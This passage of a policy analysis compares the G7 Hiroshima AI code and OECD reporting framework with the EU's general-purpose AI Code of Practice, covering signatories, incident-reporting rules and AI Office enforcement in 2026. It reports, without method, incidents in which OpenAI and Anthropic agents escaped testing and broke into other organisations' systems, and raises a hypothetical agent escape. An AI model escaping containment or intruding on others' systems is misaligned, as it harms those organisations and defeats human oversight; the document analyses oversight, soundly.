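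| Penalty | None | None for refusing to sign; fines for breaking the AI Act |

### Eleven actions and a questionnaire

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process when it chaired the G7 in 2023, and the G7 published its code of conduct that October. The code lists 11 actions that developers should take, including assessing risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Several of these actions repeat promises that American companies had made to the White House three months earlier.

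*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hiroshima Process as the first multilateral initiative to define its scope by what AI systems can do. But the code gives no way to measure those capabilities, so a company whose best model is a few months behind the leaders can decide for itself whether the code applies.

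Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states keep the decisive role in negotiating and implementing soft-law commitments on AI, even when companies take part. This describes the creation of the Hiroshima code much better than its use in practice, because governments wrote the text but companies choose whether to follow it. Governments can also join a support group, the Friends of the Hiroshima AI Process. Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, 16 belong to it, but members don't have to require anything of their companies.

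For more than a year, outsiders had no organised way to see what companies were doing about the code. The OECD introduced a reporting framework in February 2025 to fill this gap. Companies answer questions in seven areas:

- how they identify and evaluate risks;
- how they manage those risks and secure their systems;
- what they publish about their models;
- how they organise governance and handle incidents;
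- how they mark or trace AI-generated content;
- what safety research they fund;
- how their work serves wider human interests.

The OECD publishes the answers. At the launch it named 13 companies that had pledged to take part. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). Neither Meta nor xAI was among them. Twenty organisations submitted answers in the first round, that spring.

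### Why the filings are hard to compare

The OECD's September 2025 analysis of the first 20 filings covered organisations from several countries and industries. Some train frontier models, while others mainly adapt or sell models that someone else trained. A telecoms company that buys its models cannot say much about how their developer tested them, so a short answer does not mean the company is careless.

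Companies also answer the questionnaire in their own words, and it does not require them to run the same tests. One company might write that it tests every model for dangerous hacking skills, while another writes that its latest model completed 30 of 200 hacking tasks and that an outside team repeated the test. Both would have answered the question. A reader could compare the second company's result with that company's result a year later, but not with the first company's, because the first gave no figure.

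No outsider has to confirm a company's answers, and the code provides no inspection that would reveal a false one. A false answer could still embarrass the company if an employee or journalist exposed it.

The filings are good evidence of formal adoption but weak evidence of uptake, because a first filing mostly describes what a company already does and there is no earlier filing to compare it with. Later rounds will be more useful, especially if a company explains when and why it began a new practice.

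### The EU code's three chapters

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. These models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build products on them. The Act states the duties briefly, and the code, drafted by 13 independent experts, turns them into detailed steps in three chapters.

Under the transparency chapter, providers should keep a standard set of documents about each model, including its design, training and energy use. The AI Office can request these documents, and companies that build on the model receive some of the information. Under the copyright chapter, providers should adopt a copyright policy, respect websites' machine-readable opt-outs from copying, and give rights holders a way to complain.

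The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception. This threshold gives companies a much clearer starting point than the Hiroshima code's reference to the most advanced systems.

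A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework explaining how it will assess and control severe risks, much as the Seoul pledge requires. It must consider four risks in particular: help with making weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Before it releases a model, it sends the AI Office a report on the risks it found and what it did about them.

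The EU code includes human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what people could already do. If 5 of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with an ordinary search engine, and 15 of 100 complete it with the model, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Among the 101 laws, guidelines and strategies that Schwab and colleagues examined, only the EU code and a British government document mention this kind of test. The EU code leaves the company to decide how much uplift is acceptable.

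The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires a company to assign four internal roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission published the report in October 2026, more than a year after the code, because it thought this part of the code needed more explanation.

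The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. A company has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health. The rules for near misses are looser. Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment and engineers stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers. Schwab and colleagues explain that the company would first judge whether the event seriously undermined its case that the model was safe. If the company decided it didn't, the AI Office might never hear about the escape.

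### What a company gains by signing

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. The code offers less protection than a European harmonised standard, because only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. Schwab and colleagues note that no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. For now, the code is the most detailed official guide to what the Commission expects.

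Signing also makes dealings with the regulator more predictable. The Commission said in 2025 that it would focus on whether signatories were following the code, and that non-signatories could expect more requests for information. A non-signatory has to show that it meets the same legal duties by other adequate means. It might list each measure in the code and explain what it does instead. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

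The possible fines are large enough to make this valuable. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million.

The code also affects companies that refuse to sign it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If he is right, companies that don't sign the code still have to compare their practices with it.

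The Act originally let the Commission make a code binding on everyone by giving it "general validity" across the EU, but a 2026 amendment removed that power. The stated reason was that codes have limited legal effect.

Researchers disagree about how far the code will reach beyond Europe. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself. If a company makes the version it sells in Europe harder to misuse, maintaining a less safe version for other markets would cost extra, so it will probably sell the same model everywhere. Christoph argues that much of the work of complying with AI rules is producing documents, and that a company can cheaply give Europeans detailed ones and everyone else brief ones. Both can be right about different parts of the code. Stronger protection against theft of a model's weights helps people everywhere,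 but regulators outside Europe may never see a risk report sent to the EU.

### Who signed, and who refused

By early August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many smaller companies. None of the best-known Chinese developers had signed. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

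Meta refused to sign the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta's general-purpose models, so Meta gave up an easier way to show compliance but remained free to choose another.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

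Meta had joined the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul pledge in 2024, but no regulator enforced either. Legal backing may have made the EU code riskier to sign, because a promise to a regulator can be used as evidence in a later dispute. But the EU code also requires more of its signatories than the earlier pledges did, particularly on copyright, so Meta might have refused to sign it even without a regulator.

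### Complaints about the drafting

Companies took a large part in the consultation, and critics said they used it to weaken the text. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the big developers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also objected to the third draft, which moved risks such as large-scale discrimination to a list that companies could treat as optional.

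According to the Commission, independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including academics, rights holders and campaign groups. This answers the criticism that only companies could comment, but it does not show whose comments changed the text. Establishing that would require comparing each draft with the submissions and meetings that came before it.

The finished code goes further than the Act in some areas. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. Meta also complained that the code went too far, which suggests that companies did not get everything they wanted. Developers may still have won important concessions, such as the freedom to set their own limits on risk.

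### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Through its AI Office, the Commission can request documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines. It has also opened separate complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on other companies' models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

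The breach raised doubts about how much the office could see. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission was asking about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on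 the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web. The office aimed its copyright and transparency requests especially at companies that had stayed out of earlier voluntary talks or had not published the required summary of their training data.

The Commission's tone hardened in September. A month earlier, an official had promised "constructive dialogue" with providers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for providers "to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

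In October Virkkunen disclosed that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The office had first looked at documents the companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

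On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act may not cover these incidents because it exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but several legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. The exemption could leave an important gap, since a model can do damage before its developer offers it to customers. Signatories to the code commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development.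 But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so breaking this commitment may have no legal consequence if the research exemption applies.

The office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Outside specialists can help, such as METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models and has a contract to support the office's methods for assessing loss of control. But outside evaluators say developers give them inconsistent access to models and often only days to test them.

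Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Similar rechecks were part of the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

### Have the signatories changed?

There is little public evidence that signing changed what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code a year before their agents broke into other organisations. Signing did not prevent these serious failures, but nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without the code, so it may still have had some effect.

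xAI offers a small sign of a change in documents. It replaced its draft safety framework with a finished one in August 2025, within weeks of signing the EU's safety chapter. But xAI had already promised the document under the Seoul pledge, so the code may have affected only the timing, or nothing at all.

Researchers could study the four risk roles more closely, because Stelling and colleagues found that in 2025 most safety frameworks said little about risk officers. The code requires signatories' frameworks to describe who oversees and owns risk. If signatories' later frameworks name these people and Meta's does not, the code would be a plausible cause. California's law complicates the comparison, because it has covered the same frameworks since January 2026.

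Much of the best evidence will stay private. Signatories to the EU code send their risk reports to the AI Office, which can ask questions about them, but the public may see only a summary. Filings under the G7's Hiroshima process are public, but no one has the power to check them.

### Official guidance in Japan and the UAE

Schwab and colleagues concluded that legal form alone is a poor guide to how much pressure a rule exerts. They studied 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the EU. They collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI, and extracted 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 85 provisions, or 22%, were in binding law.

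Japan had 25 of the provisions, none of them in binding law. The strictest were in its 2026 guideline on how the government should buy and use generative AI. Suppliers have to complete check sheets on testing, and officials verify the system before its release and again after a major update to the model. A company that ignores the guideline may lose the contract.

An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert's example was guidance on screening telecoms suppliers for national security reasons. The guidance named no company, but everyone understood which one it was aimed at. Companies then chose their suppliers accordingly, without any enforcement action.

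This might also help explain why seven of the 13 companies that first pledged to file under the Hiroshima code were Japanese. Japan's government had led the process, and companies used to following official guidance may have felt they were expected to file. They may also have wanted to support an initiative named after a Japanese city.

The UAE's central bank issued a guidance note on AI in 2026. Among other things, it asks licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The researchers classified the note as soft law because of its legal form. An expert who reviewed their findings said it works like binding law, since an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence. Banks face the same risk if they ignore AAOIFI's Sharia standards, but the central bank explicitly requires them to follow those.

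Schwab and colleagues think the relationship between a regulator and a company matters more than a document's wording. A bank supervisor already inspects the banks it writes to and can raise the subject at its next visit, while a ministry that publishes advice for the whole economy has no such opportunity. Canada's voluntary code lacks this kind of relationship, and an expert there said it has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

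The evidence for Japan and the UAE is thin. The researchers read official texts and did not observe what companies do. They interviewed people about only three jurisdictions, Canada, Chile and Japan, and relied on written expert reviews for the other 17. The claim about Japan comes from one anonymous interviewee, and the one about the UAE from expert review. Neither is backed by a count of companies that complied, or of contracts or licences lost. Nobody on the team read Arabic fluently, and they used AI-assisted translation for Arabic texts.

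The pattern could be more common than the study suggests, because the study's main method could not detect it. An expert in Chile, another of the three countries with interviews, described a similar case. The consumer agency there recommended that businesses tell customers when they are talking to an AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now tell customers this. A stronger test in the UAE would compare licensed banks with similar companies that the central bank does not supervise, before and after the guidance note.

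### What the two codes can show about endorsement

The clearest effect of the EU's endorsement is that the AI Office can now demand answers from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part in both codes. When the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures inadequate, it could require more, while the OECD could only publish what companies chose to submit.

Regulatory endorsement did not clearly bring in more companies. Most of the leading American developers that signed the EU code had also pledged to file under the Hiroshima code. Meta refused to sign the EU code and was not among the first companies to pledge under the Hiroshima code, while xAI accepted only one chapter of the EU code. A regulator's backing can encourage companies to sign because it makes compliance easier to prove, but it can also deter them, since breaking a commitment becomes riskier.

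Any difference in behaviour would be hard to attribute to endorsement alone. The EU code is more detailed than the Hiroshima code and came out almost two years later, when companies had more capable models and more experience of testing them. Suppose nine of ten companies have a clear procedure for reporting incidents in 2027, up from four in 2024. The EU's threat of fines might explain the increase, but so might the code's specific deadlines, California's law or the shock of the Hugging Face breach.

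Comparing signatories with non-signatories could show what signing adds, but it would miss most of the effect of having a regulator, because the Act binds both groups and the Commission can fine either. Comparing xAI's work on safety with its work on copyright would keep the company the same, but the two subjects differ in cost and difficulty.

Researchers could track duties that appear in the EU code but not in the Hiroshima code, such as naming the person responsible for each risk. They could then check whether companies adopted these duties after August 2025 or only once fines became possible a year later. A change at the later date would point more strongly to enforcement, since the code's text was the same on both dates. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they changed after their incidents, and their answers would be useful evidence if it published them.
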